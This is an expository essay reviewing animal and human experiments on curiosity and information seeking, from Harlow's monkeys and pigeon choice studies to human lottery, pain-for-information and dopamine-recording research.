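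*The Nature of Love* (Harlow, 1958) reports that Butler's adult monkeys, kept in a dimly lit box, opened the door again and again for hours just to look out, and that they did so more for some sights than for others. According to *Brain Maintenance*, a textbook figure based on work by Butler and Harlow, a toy train was a strong incentive and a bowl of fruit a weaker one. If the monkeys had only wanted to get away from the dark, they should have cared less about what was outside. The fruit's weaker appeal also counts against the idea that they looked out in the hope of finding food, although the train had the added advantage of moving.

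Rats also explore without a reward. They learn the layout of a maze even when there is no food in it, and they spend more time in the parts they don't know. In Warden's project at Columbia University, researchers tried to measure how strong this motive was by putting an electrified grid between a rat and a goal and counting how often the rat crossed. Because the obstacle stayed the same while the goal changed, they could compare hunger, thirst, sex, care for the young and exploration on a single scale. Rats crossed the grid to explore unfamiliar surroundings, but much less often than hungry rats crossed it for food.

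That result seems to conflict with reports, which Singh and colleagues mention, that hungry rats sometimes explore a new place before they eat. But Warden distrusted directly comparing two motives, because nobody can say how many hours without food equal a given deprivation of something else. A rat that has missed one meal may well explore first, while a starving one may not. Such choices show that exploring can compete with eating, but they don't show which motive is generally stronger.

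### Does the appeal of exploring come from food?

According to Clark Hull's theory of drives, monkeys and rats must have learned to value exploring because it led to food or met some other bodily need. They should then become eager to explore only after exploring has led to food many times, and they should lose interest when the food stops. Singh and colleagues object that animals begin exploring too early in life to have learned its value this way, and that exploring keeps its appeal without food. Either objection, if it holds, is enough to show that exploring is not a secondary reward based on food.

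The best evidence for exploration early in life comes from Harlow's laboratory, which took infant monkeys from their mothers within 12 hours of birth. Most were ten days old when they first sat in a small version of Butler's box, but one was three days old, and in its first half-hour there it looked out as persistently as the others.

The infant had been drinking milk throughout the three days. A defender of Hull can reply that each feed followed the sight of something, such as a hand or a bottle, so looking came to predict milk. Three days is long enough for this learning. With a learning rate of 0.1, a signal that always precedes milk reaches 96% of its full value after 30 feeds, which a newborn could have in that time. But an infant looks at things all day, and milk follows only a few of those looks, so looking in general is a poor predictor of milk.

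Harlow's best-known experiment tests the reply more directly, although he designed it to study affection. He raised eight infant monkeys, each with two artificial mothers, one made of bare wire mesh and the other covered in terry cloth. Four infants got their milk from the wire mother and four from the cloth one. Both groups spent far more time on the cloth mother. The infants that fed from the wire mother became less interested in her as they grew older, although every meal should have made her more attractive if affection came from food.

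When the first four of these infants were 40 to 50 days old, Harlow put them in the box and changed what they could see outside. They opened the door about equally often for the cloth mother and for another infant monkey. They opened it no more often for the wire mother than for an empty box, whichever mother had fed them. Weeks of milk from the wire mother had not made infants work harder to see her, so feeding is unlikely to explain why they want to look at things that have never fed them.

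The test involved only four monkeys, and it does not rule out another kind of learning. Infants raised without either mother looked at the cloth and wire ones equally, so the preference for the cloth mother came from experience, probably of clinging to her. When Harlow gave cloth mothers to such infants at 250 days old, the infants at first screamed and kept away. By the second session in the box, they looked at the wire mother and the empty box more than at the cloth mother. From the third session on, they looked at the cloth mother most. What a monkey most wants to see can therefore change within weeks. However, monkeys also frequently opened the door to see an empty box, which neither milk nor comfort explains.

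Exploring can keep its appeal without food, but that appeal can fade in the short run. Harlow reports that secondary rewards based on hunger and thirst fade fairly quickly in experiments, as the tone did in the earlier example once the juice stopped. By contrast, the puzzle kept his monkeys busy for twelve days. *Visual stimulus complexity and food vs. food alone as rewards for rats* notes that sights can lose their power as rewards relatively quickly when an experimenter gives many trials close together.

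This might be satiation, as when someone has eaten enough, rather than the animal learning that its forecast was wrong. Giving the animal a rest can help tell the two apart. A satiated rat should be just as keen the next day, while a rat that has learned that exploring brings no food has no reason to start expecting food again overnight. In practice the difference is less sharp, because responses that have faded through lack of reward often recover a little after a break. Continued exploring over many days is therefore better evidence than eagerness within one session.

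A defender of Hull could also argue that food still followed exploration. The monkeys ate every day and had to pick up and handle their food, so handling things in general might have stayed associated with eating, and some of its appeal might have passed to the puzzle. This can't be ruled out, but it requires the monkeys to keep treating a puzzle that never contained food like the things that did. Monkeys can learn which colour marks an open door, so they should be able to learn this difference too.

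A. K. Myers and Neal Miller (1954) tested whether hunger could produce a learned drive, as fear can. Miller had shown that rats shocked in one compartment would later work to escape from it, even after the shocks had stopped. He and Myers trained hungry rats to go from one compartment to another for food. Later, when the rats were full, the experimenters tested whether they would learn to press a bar that gave access to the other compartment. They did, but rats that had never eaten there learned just as well. Myers and Miller had failed to find a learned drive based on hunger, and concluded that the reward was probably the chance to explore the other compartment.

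One weakness of the comparison is that the rats had just eaten. Food is worth little to a full rat, so a compartment that predicts food may be worth little too, and the earlier meals might have made a difference if the rats had been hungry. But this also makes the main result more convincing, because the rats worked to enter the compartment when they had no use for food, including those that had no reason to expect any there.

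These experiments make it very unlikely that animals explore only because exploring has brought them food, but they leave open whether the animals want novelty, something to do, or knowledge. Myers and Miller considered the possibility that monotony and confinement produce a drive like boredom, which new sights reduce. Harlow's work on affection shows that a behavior can persist without food because of another reward. His infant monkeys still preferred the cloth mother after six months of separation with only occasional contact, and he rightly concluded that their attachment came from the comfort of touching something soft, not from food.

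### Pigeons that choose less food

A more recent kind of experiment comes closer to isolating the wish to know. The animal chooses between two options, waits a few seconds, and then gets either food or nothing. One option immediately produces a signal that indicates which outcome is coming. The signal is non-instrumental information, since the animal can't change the outcome. *To know or not to know?* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024) traces the method back almost 75 years, to the discovery that pigeons and rats learn to perform actions just to produce such signals.

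In *Preference for intermittent reinforcement*, Kendall (1974) gave pigeons a choice in which getting information about food meant getting less of it. Pecking one key turned on a white light, and food always followed 15 seconds later. Pecking the other turned on one of two coloured lights. As Gershman describes the design, a green light meant that food was coming and a red light meant that it wasn't, and each appeared half the time. A pigeon that always chose the coloured lights would get 50 meals from 100 choices instead of 100. Under some conditions, pigeons still preferred the coloured lights. When the colours no longer predicted anything, the birds strongly preferred the key that always brought food, so a taste for variety or gambling alone can't explain their earlier preference.

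Later experiments with Kendall's original comparison had mixed results. *Preference for 50% reinforcement over 75% reinforcement by pigeons* reports a modest preference for the option that always gave food, although some birds preferred the other option. In another experiment, six of eight pigeons strongly preferred the option with half as much food when the wait was short. In a third, pigeons chose the option with more food, and the experimenters suggested that Kendall's result might have depended on his leaving the keys unlit while the birds chose. Pigeons prefer information much more reliably when the alternative is also uncertain.

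| Option with informative lights | Alternative | Pigeons' preference |
|---|---|---|
| Food half the time | Food every time | Varies between experiments |
| Food half the time | Food 75% of the time, with a light that doesn't reveal the outcome | Informative lights |
| Food 20% of the time | Food half the time, with lights that don't reveal the outcome | Informative lights, strongly |
| Food 20% of the time | Food half the time, with lights that also reveal the outcome | None |

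In the third comparison, the pigeons gave up 60% of the food they could have had. Ajuwon and colleagues report that pigeons and starlings prefer the informative option even when the alternative yields five times as much food.

### Wanting to know or wanting good news

These pigeons seem to accept a loss in exchange for information. One explanation is that information is a primary reward, like food. If so, an animal should want information more when it is more uncertain, and should want to know about bad outcomes as well as good ones.

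The main rival explanation is secondary reward. The green light always precedes food, so it becomes rewarding, and the pigeon pecks the key that sometimes produces it. The red light should cancel this effect if good and bad news have equal weight. Suppose the pigeon expects half a meal on average after choosing the informative key. The green light raises its expectation to 1, a prediction error of 0.5, and the red light lowers it to 0, an error of −0.5. The lights are equally likely, so the errors average zero and give the bird no reason to prefer the informative key. But if negative errors have only half as much effect as positive ones, the average is (0.5 − 0.25)/2, or 0.125, and the informative key gains an advantage. A pigeon that chose the key for this reason would be pursuing good news and would have no interest in information as such.

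The last row of the table supports this explanation for pigeons. When food comes half the time, an informative light removes 1 bit of uncertainty, and when food comes 20% of the time, it removes only about 0.72 bits. A bird that wanted food and information should prefer the option with food half the time, since it offers more of both. The pigeons had no preference, as if they compared only the two lights that signaled food and ignored how often each appeared. But this version of the good-news account can't explain why some of Kendall's birds gave up guaranteed food, because his white light signaled food as reliably as the green one. The account would also have to assume that an unexpected signal of food is more attractive than an expected one.

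Gershman's theory predicts that pessimistic animals will seek information. He suggests that pigeons may be too pessimistic about the food because the delay before it arrives makes their estimate less precise, which pulls the estimate towards the little they may expect from the world in general. He cites evidence that preferences that lose the birds food occur mainly when the delay is long. But in the experiment with eight pigeons, lengthening the delay to 30 seconds weakened the birds' preferences, whichever option they had favoured, so the effect of delay may be more complicated.

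Another explanation comes from Vasconcelos and colleagues, who studied starlings and argued that information about food is nearly always useful in the wild. A starling that sees no grub in a hole can leave at once. Suppose each wait lasts 10 seconds and the bird leaves as soon as it learns that no food is coming. If the informative option gives food 20% of the time, the bird chooses it five times per meal on average but waits only once, for 10 seconds. If the other option gives food half the time but no information, the bird waits twice per meal on average, for a total of 20 seconds. The informative option is better, as long as choosing takes little time.

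This calculation fits the whole table surprisingly well. An informative option works out at 10 seconds per meal whether it brings food half the time or 20% of the time, which would explain why pigeons don't prefer either. Food every time also works out at 10 seconds, so the first comparison could easily go either way. In the laboratory the bird can't use the saved time to look for food elsewhere, but it may still choose as if it could. On this explanation, evolution favoured the preference because it helped birds get food. That doesn't tell us what the bird itself wants, and natural selection might have produced a bird that gives little weight to bad news.

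A bird might also use the warning to prepare for food, for example by moving towards the feeder, or to save energy when none is coming. Ajuwon and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain choices that make the animal miss a large share of its meals, since being ready a few seconds earlier can hardly make up for the lost food.

### What differs between species

Ajuwon and colleagues list humans, monkeys, rats, mice, pigeons and starlings among the species that prefer informative signals, but the explanation may differ between species.

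The evidence that information is a reward is weakest in pigeons. In one experiment their preference for information grew as the outcome became more uncertain, but in another it didn't. They also didn't seem motivated to get a signal that could clearly indicate only bad outcomes. The good-news account predicts this, whereas a pigeon that wanted to know what was going to happen should have wanted the signal.

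Results from rats are harder to interpret. Rats preferred the informative option even when no conspicuous signal announced that food was coming. This is some evidence that they wanted to end the uncertainty, although a rat could learn to treat the absence of a bad signal as good news. Signals for food still influenced the rats' choices more than signals for its absence, so they may have wanted both good news and less uncertainty. Unlike pigeons and starlings, rats stopped choosing information when it meant giving up a lot of food. The original foraging model couldn't explain this difference, though later versions try to.

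The best evidence for a wish to know comes from rhesus macaques, which give up some water to learn early what water reward they will get. They want information more when they are more uncertain, and they also want to know what an option they didn't choose would have brought. Enjoyment of good news about a coming reward can't easily explain that interest, because the monkey will never get the reward it didn't choose. Monkeys also prefer to get information sooner, but this is weaker evidence, because an animal that enjoys looking forward to a drink would too. Starlings show the same preference.

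Results from goldfish also complicate the good-news account. The fish learned what each option led to but showed no preference for advance information. Ajuwon and his colleagues argued that if ordinary learning about signals were enough to produce the preference, goldfish should have shown it, so species that do show it may have a further mechanism for reducing uncertainty. This is possible, but one fish species is little evidence for such a conclusion. The signals may have become less rewarding to goldfish than similar signals are to pigeons, and no one has yet tested an invertebrate.

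Even the monkeys' choices mostly concern rewards that are about to arrive. Ajuwon and colleagues point out that in most of these experiments the animals can learn only about the size or timing of food that is typically less than 15 seconds away. A curious animal should also want to know about things it can't consume, such as the layout of its habitat or what other animals are doing. Researchers also know almost nothing about when in life the preference for advance information appears, so the argument from newborn monkeys can't be extended to this preference. Adults could still have learned it because information was usually useful to them.

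### Interest and pleasure

Nicholas Humphrey studied what rhesus monkeys prefer to look at, partly to find out whether interest differs from pleasure. He warned that an animal's preference for one sight over another doesn't by itself show the reason for it (Humphrey, 1972). A monkey may look at a picture because it is pleasant or because it is puzzling, and the experimenter records the same choice either way.

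Researchers can ask people whether they feel curious, but they can't ask animals. Ajuwon and colleagues compare this problem to that of studying whether animals remember particular events in their lives, because psychologists had defined such memory partly by how it feels. The psychologists Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson set the feeling aside and showed that scrub jays could remember what food they had hidden, where and when. They called this "episodic-like" memory. Ajuwon and colleagues propose a similar list of signs for curiosity, including whether an animal can later use information that had no use when it sought it, and whether it looks for more information when something unexpected happens. In one experiment, Eurasian jays spent longer inspecting cups when an experimenter had secretly swapped the food inside.

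Such tests could show that an animal's curiosity works like ours, but they wouldn't show what the animal feels. Harlow's count of door openings would be the same whether the three-day-old monkey enjoyed the view, found the box unpleasant and felt better when the door opened, or was drawn to look without feeling much at all.

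## Experiments on what people give up to find things out

Most experiments on human curiosity resemble those on pigeons and macaques. Researchers offer people information that can't change what happens next, and record what they will give up to get it. Unlike the animals, people can also say how they expect the information to make them feel.

### Paying to hear a result early

Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016), in *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, ran a lottery for staff and students of the University of Melbourne, with 40 players in each of two experiments. Each round paid 20 Australian cents or nothing, with equal probability. Before the result appeared, five cards turned over one by one. Players chose which of two sets of cards to watch. In one set, a majority of black cards meant a win and a majority of red meant a loss. In the other, the colours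 were unrelated to the result. The informative set cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, and players paid only if they won. Both sets took equally long, and the result always appeared at the end, so paying only let players learn it a few seconds earlier.

Players chose the informative cards on 44% of rounds in the first experiment and 43% in the second. They clearly preferred these cards when the information was free, and chose them less often as the price rose. A player who bought information at every price would have lost about 11% of the available winnings. On average, players gave up just under 3%, or roughly 30 cents in an hour. Bennett and colleagues call such costs considerable, which seems an overstatement, but a player interested only in money would have paid nothing.

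Some of these purchases could have been accidental key presses, so an average above zero is weak evidence that players wanted the information. Bennett and colleagues therefore compared two models of the first experiment, both of which allowed for random choices. In one, the value of a choice depended only on money, while the other also subtracted a penalty for prolonged uncertainty. The second model fitted 37 of the 40 players better, and it still fitted better overall when the free rounds were excluded.

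Players' interest didn't decline noticeably over the 112 rounds of the first experiment. If they bought information because they expected it to help them win, they had plenty of time to learn that it didn't. This counts somewhat against the learned-means hypothesis, although a habit formed over twenty years of mostly useful information may not weaken within an hour.

The basic result has held up. Brydevall, Bennett and colleagues (2018), in *The neural encoding of information prediction errors during non-instrumental information seeking*, replicated it with 22 people, who chose the informative cards on 39% of rounds on average, with individuals ranging from 15% to 100%. *The effect of noninstrumental information on reward learning* found that people also give up money for early news when they have to learn the odds from experience. According to *The availability of non-instrumental information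 increases risky decision-making*, people take more risks when a gamble comes with early news of its outcome. This last result is useful because nobody asked the participants to put a price on information, and people who are asked directly may buy some because they think the experimenter expects it.

People will also accept pain to find things out. In *When knowledge hurts* (Bode, Sun and colleagues, 2023), 40 people watched tosses of a coin whose two coloured sides were worth different numbers of points. They saw which colour won, but they could learn how much each colour was worth only by accepting a burst of heat on the forearm. The experimenters adjusted the heat for each person to produce what that person rated as low, moderate and high pain. The three levels averaged about 38, 42 and 46 degrees. Refusing the heat didn't shorten the round, and players received their points either way.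 They accepted even the high pain nearly half the time.

Everyone in Bennett's lottery eventually learned the result, but here a player who refused the heat never found out what that toss had won her. Players who accepted the heat did so for the knowledge itself, not just to get it sooner. One weakness is that players who refused had to watch a coin that told them nothing, and some people might accept a little heat to have something to follow.

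People accepted pain to learn the result of a coin toss more often when the average prize was larger and when the two prizes were further apart. This suggests that they care what the information is about, because a fair coin leaves one bit of uncertainty whatever the prizes are, and someone who valued information only by the number of bits would have been equally interested in every toss.

### Pens, magic tricks and electric shocks

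Christopher Hsee and Bowen Ruan studied whether people would satisfy their curiosity even when finding out could be unpleasant. The first experiment in their 2016 paper, *The Pandora Effect*, involved 54 students who were waiting for what they thought was the real study. Ten trick pens lay in front of them, supposedly left over from an earlier study. For half of the students, stickers showed which five pens would give a shock. The others knew only that some of the pens would. The Association for Psychological Science's *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes* reports that students who didn't know which pens would shock them clicked about five, compared with about three for those who knew.

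The two groups differed less in shocks than in clicks. According to Scientific American's *Curiosity Is Not Intrinsically Good*, half of the pens were live, so five clicks on unmarked pens would bring two or three shocks. Students with marked pens clicked about one harmless pen and two live ones, although they knew which were which. Some of the clicking therefore probably came from boredom or curiosity about what a shock feels like.

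*Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* supports this interpretation. When experimenters left people alone with their thoughts and a shock device, a large majority of those who used it tried all four types of shock. Fewer people used the device if they had already felt each type. A small number gave themselves hundreds of shocks, perhaps to test how much they could stand.

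Hsee and Ruan's third experiment used sounds instead of shocks. Students could click 48 buttons, each of which played either running water or fingernails on a chalkboard. Those whose buttons were mostly unmarked clicked about 39, compared with 28 for those whose buttons were mostly marked. People who clicked more felt worse afterwards. This is some evidence against the view that people click to feel better, though they may not have foreseen how they would feel.

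Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020), in *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger*, offered knowledge closer to what curious people ordinarily want. Volunteers who hadn't eaten for at least two hours watched a magic trick or looked at a picture of food, and rated how much they wanted the secret or the food. A wheel of fortune then showed their chance of winning, from one in six to five in six, and they decided whether to gamble. If they won, they got a token that might bring them the secret or the food after the experiment, and if they lost, they got one that might lengthen an electric shock. Each of them had felt the shock beforehand, and it was uncomfortable but not painful. Nobody received one in the end, though most had expected to.

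In the first experiment, with 32 people, participants were more likely to gamble on a trick when they were more curious about it, even allowing for the risk. Curiosity influenced their choices about as much as appetite did. To test whether curiosity simply made people feel lucky, Lau and colleagues asked another 29 people to estimate their chances before deciding. Curiosity had no detectable effect on the estimates, but it still predicted who would gamble.

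Another 61 people made similar choices in a brain scanner, 31 of them with magic tricks and 30 with trivia questions. When a trick, a question or some food appeared, the lower part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds to rewards, was more active if the person went on to gamble. At the moment of decision, the upper part and the dopamine-producing midbrain were more active too. The pattern was much the same for knowledge and food. Lau and colleagues conclude that curiosity probably creates an urge similar to the one a hungry person feels on seeing food.

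That conclusion goes a little beyond the scans. They compared accepted gambles with refused ones, so part of the overlap may come from deciding to gamble. In *Broad brain networks support curiosity-motivated incidental learning of naturalistic dynamic stimuli*, Meliss, Tsuchiyagaito and colleagues (2024) scanned 50 people who watched magic tricks without gambling. Curiosity was associated with activity in parts of the cortex that deal with uncertainty and attention, not in the reward network, although its effect on memory did involve dopamine areas. Similarly, in *The effect of intrinsic and extrinsic motivation on memory formation*, curiosity about trivia engaged areas at the side of the brain that help people search what they know, while the prospect of money engaged dopamine areas.

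The secrets weren't necessarily useless, either. Someone who learns how a trick works can impress her friends with it, and trivia is good for conversation. A defender of the learned-means hypothesis could say that people risked a shock so they could impress or entertain others later. This explanation doesn't work for the lotteries, because a 20-cent win isn't worth telling anyone about.

### People underestimate the pull

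In an unpublished study from 1998, George Loewenstein and two colleagues asked people to choose between a candy bar and the answers to trivia questions they had just attempted. A second group predicted which they would choose, and fewer of them expected to choose the answers than the first group actually did. Kim, Sakaki and Murayama (2023), in *Metacognition of curiosity*, point out that the second group had seen only one sample question and its answer, which may have satisfied their curiosity before they made their prediction.

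Kim and colleagues avoided this problem in five online experiments with 243 people. A card lay face down for five seconds and earned points if it showed a heart. Players could turn it over early, but this lost them up to 20 points and didn't change the card or shorten the round. Before each block of eight rounds, they predicted how often they would do this (in one experiment, how often someone like them would). On average, they turned cards early about 6.6 percentage points more often than predicted, and they kept underestimating in later blocks.

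In a further experiment with 336 people, the half who made no prediction turned over more cards than the others. Thinking about the choice in advance seems to restrain people. However, the points were a less precise measure of what people gave up than Bennett's cents, because players didn't know how much money the points were worth.

These results don't fit the idea that people predict how much knowing will please them and decide what to give up on that basis. In *The seductive lure of curiosity*, FitzGibbon, Lau and Murayama suggest that people may feel a pull towards information that is partly separate from any enjoyment they expect, much as a smoker can crave a cigarette he won't enjoy. If so, the pleasure hypothesis would be wrong about at least some of these choices. But Kim and colleagues asked people what they would do, not how they would feel. People could underestimate how often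 they will turn cards because they underestimate how unpleasant the wait will be.

### Could people be paying for relief?

A hedonist can accept everything so far if not knowing is unpleasant, as Loewenstein proposed in his 1994 information-gap theory. Whether a person notices a gap in her knowledge depends on what she already knows. In his example, someone who knows the capitals of 3 of the 50 American states thinks of the three she knows, while someone who knows 47 thinks of the three she is missing. Curiosity should therefore grow as the gap gets smaller, which would explain why people find it hard to put down a detective novel just before the last chapter.

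On this theory, Bennett's players were paying to shorten their suspense. But, as with the formal models of curiosity, they would make the same choices if they felt no discomfort and simply valued the news. Bennett and colleagues say that replacing their model's penalty for uncertainty with a bonus for information need not change its predictions.

Their second experiment can be used to tell the two apart, though they don't use it this way. The cards turned over every one, three or five seconds, and people wanted the informative cards slightly less at the slowest speed than at the fastest. If discomfort builds up with each second of suspense, they should have wanted them more, because the cards would prevent five times as much discomfort at the slowest speed. This is a problem for the simplest version of the relief theory, although the effect was small, and people may care less about relief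 that is further away.

Measuring how people feel while they are curious would give more direct evidence. In *Uncertainty increases curiosity, but decreases happiness*, one group rated how happy they were that a lottery would be played, and another rated how curious they were about its outcome. More uncertain lotteries made people more curious but less happy, as Loewenstein would predict. But the ratings came from different people, and someone may dislike an uncertain lottery because she dislikes risking money, even if she enjoys wondering how it will turn out.

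If curiosity is a discomfort, people who find uncertainty hardest to bear should seek the most information. The evidence for this is mixed. In the heat-pain study, anxious participants chose information more often when the pain was low, but not when it was moderate or high. In *Uncertain world*, children pressed slightly more buttons to get information when they were more uncertain, but those who tolerated uncertainty badly pressed no more than the rest. *Non-instrumental information seeking is resistant to acute stress* reports that stress had little effect on the demand for useless information.

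The relief theory also has to explain why people seek out curiosity if it is unpleasant, as millions do when they buy detective novels. Loewenstein's answer is that the pleasure of finding out can make up for the earlier discomfort, as a walker may enjoy a cold drink more for having been thirsty. This is reasonable, but it lets the theory explain both why people give something up to end their curiosity and why they give something up to start it. Without a separate measure of the discomfort, it is hard to see which choices the theory rules out.

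### Choices people expect to regret

An experiment could separate the wish to know from the wish for relief from curiosity by offering relief without the answer. Suppose people who are curious about a magic trick can pay either to learn the secret or to do something so absorbing that they quickly forget about it. If they want only to stop feeling curious, they should choose the cheaper option. If they will pay more for the secret, relief can't be all they want, though they might also be paying for the pleasure of insight.

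Choices that people expect to regret would be better evidence, because they would rule out that pleasure as well. Before choosing, each person would estimate how she would feel with the answer and without it, including any frustration at not knowing, both in the next few minutes and a week later. If she expects to feel worse with the answer at both times and still chooses it, she isn't choosing it for pleasure or relief. Both estimates are needed because someone might knowingly accept feeling worse for a week to relieve unbearable frustration now.

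Hsee and Ruan's last experiment comes fairly close to this. People saw obscured pictures of centipedes, cockroaches and other insects, and could click to reveal them. Those who didn't know which insect they would see clicked more and felt worse. People clicked less and felt better when the experimenters first asked them to predict how they would feel about their choice. Many people, then, take their feelings into account once reminded, which favours the hedonist. But it also suggests that they weren't thinking about their feelings without a reminder. The most informative people would be those who predicted that a picture would make them feel worse and revealed it anyway, but an average can't show how many there were.

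In 2021, Lily FitzGibbon, Asuka Komiya and Kou Murayama reported that people would pay to find out how much more they could have won in a game that was already over, although the answer often made them feel regret. PsyPost's *Neuroscientists identify brain regions that drive curiosity for what might have been* describes a brain-scanning study of the same kind of curiosity, with 38 people in the final analysis. Participants played a version of a game in which players earn money by pumping up a balloon on a screen and have to stop before it bursts.

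Once a player has stopped safely, learning when the balloon would have burst can't increase her winnings from it. But a player who pays for news that brings regret may not have expected to regret paying. She may have hoped to hear that she stopped just in time, or thought the answer would help her with the next balloon. To exclude these motives, an experimenter would have to tell her beforehand that she had stopped much too early, make this the last balloon, and see whether she still paid to learn exactly when it would have burst.

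### Learning and how it feels

Lotteries are a poor model of a mathematician's curiosity, because their results teach people nothing about anything else. Alexandr Ten and colleagues (2021) let almost 400 people choose freely among learning activities of varying difficulty, including one that was random and so impossible to learn. People used their success rate to avoid activities that were too easy. But a model that included both success rate and learning progress explained their choices better than one with success rate alone.

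This result fits Poli and colleagues' finding that people tend to stay with a task while they are improving at it. It also suggests that people don't work at something just because it is hard, or they would have stayed with the random activity. But progress and success may both be pleasant, so the result doesn't show whether people pursued learning or the satisfaction of getting better.

Bastien Blain and Robb Rutledge (2020) examined that satisfaction directly. In earlier work, Rutledge had found that people's happiness during a gambling game depended strongly on recent reward prediction errors, a result Gershman cites in support of his own theory. In the new study, players repeatedly chose between two options and had to learn from experience how likely each was to win. The size of the prize changed independently of those chances, so players couldn't use it to learn them. Every few rounds,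 players rated how happy they were.

The design separates an error about the chance of winning from an error about the amount of reward. In the examples below, the expected reward is the expected chance of winning times the prize.

| Result | Expected chance of winning | Prize in points | Error about the chance | Error about the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 0.3 | 10 | +0.7 | +7 |
| Win | 0.3 | 80 | +0.7 | +56 |
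| No win | 0.9 | 10 | −0.9 | −9 |
| No win | 0.9 | 80 | −0.9 | −72 |

The players' happiness followed their error about the chance of winning, which is the error a learner needs to improve. That error is the same size for a surprising win of 10 points as for an equally surprising win of 80. Blain and Rutledge concluded that how people learn about the world may affect their feelings more than the rewards they get.

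The size of the prize hardly affected people's mood, which seems to count against the idea that they value knowledge only for the money or food it brings. But a hedonist could also use this result, because if learning makes people happy, they may learn in order to be happy. Butler's reply applies here too. People may be happy because they have learned something they already wanted to know.

The result also supports a narrower claim about learning than the conclusion suggests. A player learns as much from an unexpected loss as from an equally unexpected win, but the loss has a negative prediction error and made people less happy. People became happier when they found that their chances were better than they had thought. The study therefore gives no reason to expect a scientist to enjoy finding that her favourite theory has failed a test, even though she learns a great deal from it.

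### Good news, bad news and what people would rather not know

People often prefer not to learn things that might upset them. Gershman cites a study by Eil and Rao (2011) in which people tended to avoid information about their intelligence or attractiveness after a hint that it would be disappointing. He also cites Oster and colleagues (2013), who found that people at risk of Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited brain disease, tend to underestimate their risk and avoid the genetic test. If people wanted knowledge regardless of how it made them feel, they should be especially keen to answer these questions.

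The preference for good news appears in lotteries too. In three experiments in *Curiosity or savouring*, people were more curious about how much they would win than about how much they would lose. Their average curiosity ratings were 2.69 for gains and 2.43 for losses in the first experiment, 2.99 and 2.29 in the second, and 2.82 and 2.49 in the third. Curiosity also rose strongly with uncertainty. In two of the experiments, this effect was about the same for gains and losses.

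The pigeons behaved differently, showing little interest in a signal that could announce only bad outcomes. People seem to have one motive that favours pleasant news and another that responds to uncertainty, regardless of whether the news is good or bad. The preference for larger prizes in the heat-pain study could come from the first motive, since someone expecting a large win has more to look forward to.

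In *How people decide what they want to know* (2020), Tali Sharot and Cass Sunstein argue that people decide whether they want a piece of information by estimating, not necessarily consciously, whether it will help them act, how it will make them feel, and whether it will improve their understanding of things they often think about. Each estimate can count for or against knowing, and people differ in how much weight they give each.

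Suppose a woman is deciding whether to have the Huntington's test. Knowing the result could help her plan her career and decide whether to have children, which might be worth 3 to her. It would also end years of wondering, worth another 2. But she rates the likely effect on her mood at −6, so the total is −1 and she declines. Her sister makes the same estimates but gives the effect on mood half as much weight, so her total is 2 and she takes the test.

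Sharot and Sunstein's account explains why one person can avoid a medical result and still stay up late to find out who committed a fictional murder. But with three estimates and three adjustable weights, it could fit almost any choice after the fact, so researchers have to measure the estimates separately before people choose. The account also doesn't clearly favor either the pleasure hypothesis or its rivals. Avoiding the result to protect one's mood is clearly about feelings, but wanting to understand something could be a separate motive, as they suppose, or people could want to understand because they expect it to feel good.

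## What brain recordings and interventions show

Someone who pays to learn a result early may want the result or the feeling that comes with it, and her choices look the same either way. Neuroscientists can look for a difference in the brain by recording how cells respond to an offer of information, and sometimes by silencing or stimulating those cells to see whether the animal still wants to know. A recording shows only that some activity accompanies curiosity, while an intervention can show that the activity contributes to it.

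### Dopamine cells that respond to water and to news of water

In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards* (2009), Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka trained two rhesus macaques, V and Z, to choose between two coloured targets by looking at one. Choosing one colour brought up a shape that showed how big the coming drink would be, while choosing the other brought up a shape unrelated to the drink's size. A few seconds after choosing, the monkey got either about a millilitre of water or a 0.04 ml drop, with equal probability whichever target it had chosen. After a few days of training, Z chose the informative colour about 80% of the time and V almost always.

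The monkeys preferred to know the size of the drink at once even when a second shape always revealed it 1.5 seconds before the drink came. The experimenters added this shape because a monkey that knows a large drink is coming might enjoy it more by getting its mouth ready, and 1.5 seconds left enough time to do that. When the experimenters swapped the meanings of the colours, the monkeys switched their choices too.

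Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka then recorded from 47 cells they took to be dopamine cells, 20 in V and 27 in Z. As expected, these cells became more active when a shape announced the large drink and less active when it announced the small one. But they also became more active when the target for information appeared, and less active when only the other target was available. Both targets led to the same amount of water on average, so the standard formula for reward prediction errors does not explain this difference in response. The difference was larger in V than in Z, and larger in Z on the days when Z chose information most often.

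The effect was modest. On average, a cell responded more strongly to the information target than to the other target about 60% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The experimenters analysed only cells that distinguished large drinks from small ones, so the result shows that cells which signal water can also signal information, but not how many dopamine cells do so.

*Seeking motivation and reward* (Kesner, Calva and Ikemoto, 2022) argues that brief dopamine responses mark potentially important events rather than rewards. That doesn't fit these 47 cells well, because the shape that signaled a small drink made them less active, even though it was as informative as the shape that signaled a large one. The claim could still be true of the dopamine cells the experimenters left out.

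Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka leave open why the monkeys valued the information. They may have wanted to end their uncertainty, or they may have been after good news, as the pigeons seemed to be. The earlier calculation for pigeons, with bad surprises counting half as much as good ones, can be extended to any probability p of a reward worth 1. The value of advance news is then:

p(1 − p) − ½(1 − p)p = ½p(1 − p)

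On the good-news account, the dopamine cells respond to the information target because it sometimes leads to a signal for a large drink.

### Separate signals and a common value

A monkey that gives up water for information has to compare their value. Many neuroscientists think the brain does this with a common currency, a signal that represents the value of different goods on a single scale. The dopamine recordings suggest such a signal, but other parts of the brain seem to represent the value of information and water separately.

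In *Orbitofrontal cortex uses distinct codes for different choice attributes in decisions*, Blanchard, Hayden and Bromberg-Martin (2015) recorded from monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes that helps to evaluate rewards. The monkeys gave up water to learn the results of gambles early, so their choices must have combined the value of water with the value of information. The recorded cells showed no systematic tendency to combine the two. As Hemmelder and Blanchard explain in HuffPost, one cell might become more active for a drink and less active for information, while another did the reverse.

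In Bussell, Badman and colleagues (2023), *Representations of information value in mouse orbitofrontal cortex during information seeking*, mice used smells to choose whether to learn about a coming drink. They too gave up water for information that didn't change the outcome. The Transmitter reports that some orbitofrontal cells responded to both information and reward, but that information and reward also had distinct patterns of activity.

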